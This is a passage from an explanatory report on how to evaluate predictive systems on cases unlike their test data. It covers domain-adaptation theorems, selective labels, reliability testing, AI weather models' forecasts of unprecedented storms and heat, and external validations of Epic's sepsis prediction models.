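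The bound is seldom much use as a number. The full theorem adds a margin for estimating d from a sample. For the rules with nine measurements, with 10,000 inputs from each setting and 95% confidence, that margin alone is 57 percentage points. The bound is loose even when P and Q are identical. If the best possible error is then 8%, λ is 16%, so the limit for a model with an 8% error is 24%. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what an evaluator has to find out, and it shows that inputs alone from the new setting are not enough.

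### Two worlds with the same test data

Suppose a hospital in 2019 uses its past records to decide whether to approve a diagnostic system, and a virus arrives the next year. In one possible world, the system happens to classify the resulting illness correctly. In another, it gets every one of those patients wrong. The hospital's records are identical in both worlds, so if the hospital would approve the system in the first world by applying a rule to those records, it would also approve it in the second.

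Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a stronger version, in which the developer also has as many inputs from the new setting as desired, but not their outcomes. In their construction, cases are closely spaced points on a line, with test cases at the odd-numbered positions and cases in use at the even-numbered ones. All the test cases are negative. The cases in use are all positive in one possible world and all negative in another. Any prediction about a case in use is right in exactly one of these worlds, so a model's error rates on those cases in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of the rates is 50% or higher.

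The two sets of inputs in this example are almost indistinguishable. Covariate shift also holds, because it restricts only the kinds of case that occur in both settings, but neither fact helps. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift cannot replace either a small d or a small λ. If d and λ are both small, covariate shift adds nothing.

Real cases are a little like the interleaved points, even though those points are a mathematical construction. A record with 50 measurements almost never repeats exactly, so an evaluator who says that the test "covered" a certain patient means that it included similar patients, and is assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it comes from medical knowledge and not from the test. Ben-David and colleagues also note that giving the missing points a tiny frequency in the test, so that overlap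 formally holds, does not change the phenomenon.

Adapting a model to the new inputs does not guarantee low error either. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that have the same training data and the same new inputs. Retraining the model on reweighted data cuts its error in use from 100% to nearly zero in one task, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. The tasks differ only in the outcomes of the new cases, which the developer does not have.

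The argument does not imply that the two worlds are equally likely. A forecaster who knows the physics of storms can dismiss most of the worlds in which a record storm behaves unlike all other storms. Such knowledge, unlike the test score, can justify approving a system for novel cases, but the approval is only as reliable as the knowledge.

### Outcomes that past decisions hid

The missing results of untested patients are an example of the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone records. Banks have the same problem, since they learn whether an applicant would repay only if they grant the loan.

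In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, half are older and half younger. Doctors order a confirming test for 80% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones. A tool errs on 10% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones. Among the 500 tested patients, whose outcomes are known, the tool makes 40 + 30 = 70 errors, or 14%, but its error rate across all 1,000 is 20%. An evaluator can correct this by weighting each tested patient by one divided by their chance of being tested. Each tested younger patient then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each tested older patient 1/0.2 = 5 times, which gives 20%.

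If the tool moves to a hospital where 80% of the patients are older, its error rate rises to 26%. To estimate that from the first hospital's data, the evaluator multiplies the two weights. Ulichney and Coston prove the general formula:

error under Q = average over P of [q(X)/p(X)] × [D/π(X)] × L

D is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if not, π(X) is the chance that a patient with recorded features X has a known outcome, and L is the error on that patient. In the example, a tested older patient counts 8 times (1.6 × 5) and a tested younger one counts 0.5 times (0.4 × 1.25).

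The formula rests on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded features, doctors' choice of whom to test has nothing to do with the outcome.
- The shift between hospitals is pure covariate shift.
- Every kind of patient in the first hospital had some chance of a test.
- Every kind of patient in the second hospital also occurs in the first, and none is too much more common in the second.

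No data of this kind can directly test the first two assumptions. The first fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey and nobody records that reason.

Multiplying two sets of estimated weights produces unstable results, so Ulichney and Coston use a more elaborate estimator. It uses the labelled cases to predict the tool's error for each kind of patient, then averages those predictions over the new hospital's patients. It then corrects the average using the weighted gaps between predicted and actual errors at the old hospital. The remaining bias depends on the product of the mistakes in the error predictions and the mistakes in the weights, which is much smaller than either when both are small.

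They tried it on intensive-care records from several US hospitals, with a model trained at one and evaluated for three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The main experiment used real patients but simulated their outcomes, so that the researchers would know the model's true error. They made older patients more likely to have the outcome but less likely to have it recorded. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more on age. The estimator's advantage was smaller when measured by the estimates' total error, which also includes random scatter. At two hospitals, one of the simpler methods did about as well, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

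Ulichney and Coston then used real laboratory results, such as raised levels of BNP, a marker of heart strain. For BNP, the uncorrected error rate was significantly lower than their own estimate at two of the three hospitals. If their estimate is right, a buyer relying on the uncorrected rate would have been too optimistic, but nobody can check because the untested patients have no results. In simulations that broke the assumptions, every method became more biased under concept shift and when an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and outcome.

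### How many failure-free cases a claim needs

Some buyers want to know only that a serious failure is very unlikely. If a system fails on each case independently with probability p, it gets through n cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no failures, an evaluator can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would give this result less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

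To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 case in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. The test is hard to pass, because a system that fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. To have an even chance, it must fail no more than about once in 43,000 cases.

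A dangerous situation that arises once in 1,000 cases will appear about 30 times in a test of 30,000 cases. Even if the system handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that it fails there less than once in 100 times takes 300 examples, all handled correctly, which requires about 300,000 ordinary cases. A test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of not including the situation at all.

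The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble those in use. If the 1,000 cases in the earlier table had produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.3% for the test's own mix of cases. For the half-and-half mix it would be 1.5%, because all the failures might occur in the rare kind, where 100 cases without a failure rule out only rates above 3%. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, also depends on how the test cases relate to those in use. The cases must also be independent. Thirty thousand readings from 300 patients are not 30,000 independent cases, because a system that misjudges a patient once will probably do so again an hour later.

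A Bayesian calculation gives a similarly modest result. Someone who starts by considering every failure rate equally likely and then sees n clean cases should put the chance that the next n are also clean at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than half when n is large.

### Very high reliability

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it would run an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

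Developers hoped to do better by removing faults one at a time and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over the first six faults. The fitted trend implied that the developers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

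Requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They observed that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that it met its targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

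These results concern extreme targets, and few people would demand one failure in a billion from a tool whose advice a doctor reviews. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them fast. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets the same target.

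Many decision-support systems are this slower kind, and a hospital can run one on stored records much faster than patients arrive. But the evaluator must know the right answer to every test, and those 1.3 years of testing would require more than 400 million cases. For a sepsis tool, each case would have to come from a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis.

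## Experiments on events absent from the training data

An experiment can sometimes settle how a particular system will behave on a novel case, though no theorem can. Researchers remove one kind of case from the training data, retrain the system and test it on the removed cases. Weather forecasting suits such experiments because decades of global data record which events have happened before, and forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right.

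Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, while AI weather models learn from past data how the atmosphere changes. A typical AI model takes the state of the global atmosphere, estimates the state six hours later, and uses that estimate as its next input, repeating this until the forecast covers ten days or more. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model.

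### Training a model without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model trained only on weaker tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) could forecast the strongest ones. They used Nvidia's FourCastNet and made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, and set the cut-off at 988 hectopascals (hPa). In ERA5, this roughly separates storms in Categories 1 and 2 on the five-step hurricane scale from those in Categories 3 to 5.

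| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A random quarter of the samples, none with a strong storm | About the same as with the full set |
| No strong storms | The quarter of the samples with a strong storm anywhere in the tropics | Far too weak |
| No strong Pacific storms | Samples with a strong storm in the western Pacific | For Pacific storms, between the full set and no strong storms |
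| No strong Atlantic storms | Samples with a strong storm in the North Atlantic | For Atlantic storms, between the full set and no strong storms |

Sun and colleagues trained five copies of FourCastNet on each training set, each from a different random start, for 25 models in all. Training each copy took about a week on four processors. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For each storm, they ran every copy from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 5,100 forecasts for a given stage of the storms for each of the first three training sets in the table.

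The random-removal set controlled for the smaller amount of training data. Models trained on it did about as well as those trained on everything, so the missing storms caused the poor forecasts, not the loss of a quarter of the data.

The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. But the storms they forecast stopped strengthening at a pressure near 980 hPa. If a storm was already strong when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. For example, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from the models trained on complete or randomly reduced data fell below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening, and none fell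 below 980 hPa in five days.

Nothing in these forecasts would have alerted a user to the error. All 255 runs predicted a moderate storm, and forecasters normally treat agreement between runs as a reason for confidence. The usual evaluation before release would also have missed the problem, because the scores for global weather were similar with and without strong storms in the training data.

The training data without strong tropical storms still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics can have pressures just as low. These examples did not help the model forecast strong tropical storms, because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat released by condensing moisture drives tropical cyclones, and their winds strengthen sharply as the pressure falls. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive mid-latitude storms, where very low pressure often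 occurs with light winds. An evaluator who had compared only the range of pressures in training and in use would have wrongly concluded that the training data covered Category 5 storms.

Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The models trained without strong Pacific storms forecast that all 13 Category 5 storms there would intensify, and they matched the models trained on full data for three of them. The models trained without strong Atlantic storms had similar success in the Atlantic, but that was an easier test because only about 9% of the strong storms were in the Atlantic, compared with about half in the western Pacific.

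Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts satisfied a basic balance between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones. The forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, even when they came from models trained on all the data. Those models still forecast strong storms much better than the others did, so enforcing the balance might not fix the failure.

The experiment covers one early AI model and one kind of event. In their article for SIAM News, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues say they expect the main results to apply more or less to other AI weather models, but they have not repeated the experiment on any. The test was also severe. The forecasts went about 8 hPa past the cut-off, whereas reaching Category 5 required going at least 18 hPa past it. The models might have passed a gentler test with a storm only slightly stronger than any in the training data.

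### Extrapolation and translocation

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall over a 100 by 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, nearly twice the previous maximum of 33 mm. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, forecast a peak of about 41 mm eight days ahead and 55 mm five days ahead. Another AI model, FuXi, got the time and place right five days ahead but forecast only about 25 mm.

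*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data for that region. In extrapolation, the model learns from weaker storms in the same region. In translocation, it learns from storms of equal or greater strength in other regions, provided that the same physical processes drive them. In the cyclone experiment, the model showed translocation between oceans but no significant extrapolation from weak storms to Category 5.

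The direct test for Dubai would be to remove similar storms in other regions from the training data and retrain GraphCast, but this would take too much computing, so Sun and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. The training data contained many storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north with at least as much rain. They also calculated how small changes in the weather at each point on the globe would alter GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai six hours later, and found that points from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some effect. This second result is weak support for translocation, because the forecast could depend on distant inputs even if the model had learned nothing from distant storms.

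A test for extrapolation used the five heaviest storms of this type in 2020–2023, which brought 90–100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 mm, so these storms were rare but not new. Its five-day forecasts still peaked at only 30–60 mm. Extrapolation probably doesn't explain the model's success in Dubai, since it fell this far short on storms within its training range.

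However, models can underestimate extreme events for reasons other than novelty. AI weather models tend to smooth out small features such as bands of intense rain, and FuXi does this more the further ahead it forecasts. Its one-day forecast for Dubai was 44 mm, more than anything in the local training data, so Sun and colleagues attribute its low five-day forecast largely to smoothing.

Whether a case counts as novel also depends on which data the evaluator compares it with. The Dubai storm was novel for Dubai but only rare for the Northern Hemisphere. An evaluator who checks only local history will count too many events as novel, while one who checks the global range of a single measurement, such as air pressure, will count too few.

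### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied a much larger set of unprecedented events without retraining any model. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 for 1979–2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record, so a mild day could set a January heat record. In 2020 they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so the number of separate weather events was far smaller.

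The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES. Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every forecast length, with the widest gap in the shortest forecasts. The pattern was the same in 2018.

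The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, erring toward the old record in both cases. HRES had a similar but much milder bias for heat and wind, and its errors on cold records hardly grew. The AI models also forecast too few records.

The three AI models tended to make mistakes on the same events. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the same biases from shared training data. If so, a weather service that consults a second AI model gets a less independent check than it might expect.

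### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days, to test how well they predict extremes, rewards exaggeration. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose 100 days begin with identical weather, and the temperature later reaches 42 °C on ten of them and 36 °C on the other 90. One forecaster always predicts the average, 36.6 °C, and another always predicts 42 °C. On the ten hot days, the first is wrong by 5.4 degrees and the second is right. Over all 100 days, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1.8 degrees for the first and 5.7 for the second. Someone who tested them only on the hot days would therefore choose the forecaster that is worse overall.

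In one check, Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting the cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This selection does not favor a model that exaggerates, because its false alarms count against it. HRES still had smaller errors, although on far fewer cases. Using all cases, they also compared what share of actual records each model forecast and what share of its forecast records occurred. For any given share of records correctly forecast, HRES had fewer false alarms than GraphCast.

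These checks make mere exaggeration an unlikely explanation for HRES's lead, but they do not show that the AI models failed because the events were novel. All three AI models date from about 2023 and give a single forecast. Developers often train such models, including GraphCast, to minimise squared error. This teaches a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, like the first forecaster in the example. If the hot days reached 44 °C instead of 42 °C, the best average forecast would be 36.8 °C and its error on those days would grow from 5.4 to 7.2 degrees. Even a perfect forecast of the average can therefore have errors that grow with the margin of the record. The developers of Pangu-Weather and FuXi minimised absolute error, which favours the median of the possible outcomes. In the example, the median is 36 °C and its error on the hot days would grow from 6 to 8 degrees. HRES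 instead calculates a single possible course of the weather, which can be extreme.

### Tests of newer models

Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. Two preprints from October 2026 compare these systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts, so both sets of forecasts give probabilities. Both preprints dispute how far the results of Zhang and colleagues apply.

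In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, on heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the length of the forecast, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but its other scores remained worse than those of the AI systems.

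Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on the same year. Their score covers every case but counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble. When the researchers raised the threshold to two standard deviations of local variability beyond the record, the advantage grew to 55–62%. Results for wind were mixed, and one of the four systems did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

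The growing advantage for heat is limited evidence that the AI systems forecast extreme heat better. Only 28 combinations of place and time in 2022 exceeded the highest heat threshold, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, three of the four AI systems did worse than the physics-based ensemble. Their better scores came from the other cases, where they gave less probability to extreme heat that never came. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but a city also needs good forecasts of the heatwaves that do arrive. For extreme cold two days ahead, all four AI systems did better than the ensemble on the events that occurred.

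Both preprints found that the ranking can depend on which dataset the evaluator treats as the truth. The usual choices are ERA5 and the analysis from which ECMWF starts its daily forecasts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the daily analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts from the older AI models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. On temperature records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5 but larger errors when measured against the daily analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets.

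Weather stations provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for record heat were 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. The newer AI systems appear to be better at forecasting record heat, but 50–52% of station records were still hotter than every forecast from either AI system, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

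Tropical cyclones remain harder. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 storms. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. The missing-storm experiment had shown the same difference between forecasts of path and strength. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not unusual even when the cyclone is. None of these three studies tested AIFS, ECMWF's own AI system.

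None of the new studies removed strong events from the training data, so their results do not overturn the missing-storm experiment. A record temperature in one place can be ordinary in another, so a model trained on the whole world may forecast it by translocation. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may be limited in extrapolating beyond their training data, but conclude that such limits do not currently make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's. Testing whether WeatherNext 2 can forecast a kind of storm that is absent from its training data worldwide would require retraining it without storms of that kind.

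### Training on simulated extremes

Reweighting cannot make up for storms missing from the training data, and waiting for more data is slow. An event that happens once in 1,000 years has about a 4% chance of appearing in a 40-year record and only a 33% chance of appearing in a 400-year one. According to UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*, the team that ran the missing-storm experiment proposes adding extreme events generated by physics-based models to the training data.

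Hassanzadeh's conference talk, *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, reported that further training on a handful of simulated extremes enabled AI models to forecast very rare events accurately. A press release carried by Smart Cities Dive says that as few as five cases can produce a substantial improvement, but it gives no test scores. The claim that a few examples are enough still needs a published test. It is plausible, because the models trained without strong storms in one ocean also needed only some relevant examples from elsewhere.

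Simulating very rare storms with physics-based models takes a lot of computing, so researchers are looking for quicker methods. One is rare-event sampling, which concentrates computing on simulations that are heading towards an extreme. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that can calculate how each small change in the starting conditions would affect the outcome, and adjusted those conditions step by step. The altered Fiona followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. However, the weather model was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and Hakim and Agrawal do not know how this affected the result.

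The AI model can learn any error in the simulator during training, and testing it only on storms from the same simulator won't reveal that error. A stricter test would be to train the model on simulated strong storms alone and then use it to forecast real ones. Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of storm that someone thought to simulate. Adding those storms to the training data makes them rare rather than absent, but other kinds of event would still be missing.

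### Fields without physical equations

Weather services can fall back on a physics-based model if an AI model fails, compare the two before relying on either, and use the physics-based model to create examples missing from the training data. Doctors have equations for some processes, such as the spread of a drug through the body, but none that would generate the symptoms of an unknown disease. A simulated patient with such a disease would reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulation. Military planners likewise have no equations for an enemy's decisions.

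Removing cases and retraining does not require equations. The developer of a tool that predicts which patients will soon need a ventilator could remove every patient with influenza from the training data, retrain the tool and test it on those patients. A second version, trained with the same number of other patients removed, would serve as a control. Removing the influenza patients of only one hospital would then show whether examples from other hospitals make up for the loss. Most clinical risk models train much faster than a weather model, so the developer could repeat this for dozens of diseases. If the tool handled nearly all of them well, the developer could have some confidence in it for a new respiratory disease, but only if that disease harmed the lungs in a similar way to the old ones. A good average over withheld situations is less reassuring in war, because an enemy who knows how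 a system works can look for the situation it handles worst.

The Category 5 result also suggests that, when pooling data, similar causes matter more than similar measurements. Deep winter storms with similar pressures did not prepare FourCastNet for tropical cyclones, but tropical cyclones from another ocean did. Similarly, records of patients whose blood oxygen fell because of heart failure may be little use for a new lung infection, even if the oxygen readings match. The judgment of doctors who understand the causes is a better guide to which records are relevant than a comparison of the readings.

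The forecaster's dilemma arises in any field where people review warnings only after a disaster. A hospital that examines only the patients who died of sepsis will favour a tool that raises alarms about everyone. An inquiry into a surprise attack can make the same mistake by searching old reports for a system or analyst that predicted it. It also needs to count the attacks each predicted that never happened.

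## Tests on data from other places and times

External validation tests a finished system on data from elsewhere or from another time, such as another hospital or a later year. Unlike tests in which developers withhold one kind of case from training, it involves differences that nobody chose, and usually several at once.

### How an external validation works

The evaluator first freezes the system so nobody can adjust it after seeing the new data. If the developer retrains it at the new site, the result reflects the retraining as well as the original system. The evaluator then picks a hospital or a period and includes every eligible patient, because a hand-picked sample could contain easier cases than the real mix of patients.

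The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as the outcome. Sepsis has several official definitions, and each gives a different onset time. Only scores from before onset can count as predictions. A sepsis tool may score a patient hundreds of times during a stay, so evaluators usually take the highest score before onset as the tool's result for that patient.

Evaluators run the system on data from other places and times, then measure discrimination (usually with AUROC), calibration and alert burden. Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff would receive, or the number they would have to check to find one real case.

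### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to hospitals. Its first sepsis model, released in 2018, was a fixed formula that combined information from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it with data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had not supplied any of the training data. The test used 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

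Wong and colleagues counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The model gave that score in 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, but only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors had given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

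The move to a new hospital explains only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on two differences in method. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and dropped scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said the two sides disagreed about how to define the onset and timing of sepsis, but he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

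In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues used 77,582 stays at the same hospital system to measure the effect of timing. They calculated the results three times, counting fewer scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
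| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before clinicians first acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

"Acted" here means that clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, they did so before the patient met the criteria. The first model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could simply reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

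The early scores may have carried some information, even though their AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The earliest cut-off leaves the model with less data on each septic patient and fewer scores from which to take the highest, and both could lower the septic patients' results. The difference between 0.87 and 0.62 is still striking, because the model, hospital and patients are the same and only the choice of scores differs.

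### Why results differ between hospitals

Researchers later tested the same model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's AUROC, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and between 0.66 and 0.72 at the three where 4–5% did.

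AUROC can fall when the patients without sepsis are sicker, but a higher frequency of sepsis does not by itself lower it. Suppose a tool scores a septic patient above a seriously ill patient without sepsis 75% of the time, and above someone with a sprained ankle 95% of the time. If all the patients without sepsis are seriously ill, the AUROC is 0.75. If three-quarters of them have sprained ankles and the rest are seriously ill, the same tool's AUROC is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.90. The researchers in the nine-hospital study gave a similar explanation, that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

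Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found this effect within one hospital group. They ran a newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham while hiding its scores from clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, but 0.92 among patients sent home from the emergency department and 0.75 among those admitted from it. More than two-thirds of the encounters ended with the patient going home, which raised the overall figure.

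The AUROC also changed with the definition of sepsis. On the same encounters, it was 0.85 with the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, 0.89 with the one most common in research, and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's hospital quality rules. The number of septic patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Two hospitals can therefore report different AUROCs for the same tool even if it works equally well in both. A buyer needs to know which patients and which definition of the disease each test used before treating the difference as a sign of distribution shift.

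### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which replaced the formula with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so it depended much less on decisions doctors had already made.

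Staff would still have faced many false alerts. At thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. When the researchers judged each score separately, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one that preceded sepsis within four hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital could not safely copy another's threshold.

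The researchers also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, because the developer advises against using scores from that hour if no count is available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded cases count as missed, the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught about 42% of all cases there. However, doctors may have recognised many of the excluded cases without help.

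All four health systems had tuned the model locally, so the study did not test a frozen system. Staff could also see the alerts. The study's definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help a patient meet the definition and make the model look more accurate. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which is some evidence against a large effect. The definition also left out septic patients whom nobody treated, which is another example of the selective labels problem.

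### How often performance falls

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 external validations of Epic's tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. For the five tools with more than one study, they compared the average AUROC with Epic's own figure.

| Tool | Epic's figure | Average in external tests | Range in external tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
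| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The external average was lower for all five tools, but only barely for the deterioration tool, compared with 0.15 for the missed-appointments tool. Some of the lowest results came from special groups of patients, such as the 0.51 for readmission, which came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital. Epic told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and pointed to the newer sepsis model's results at the four health systems. That is a fair reply about the current sepsis model, but it does not explain why the earlier figures were too high. According to Epic, more than 100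 organisations still used the first sepsis model in August 2025.

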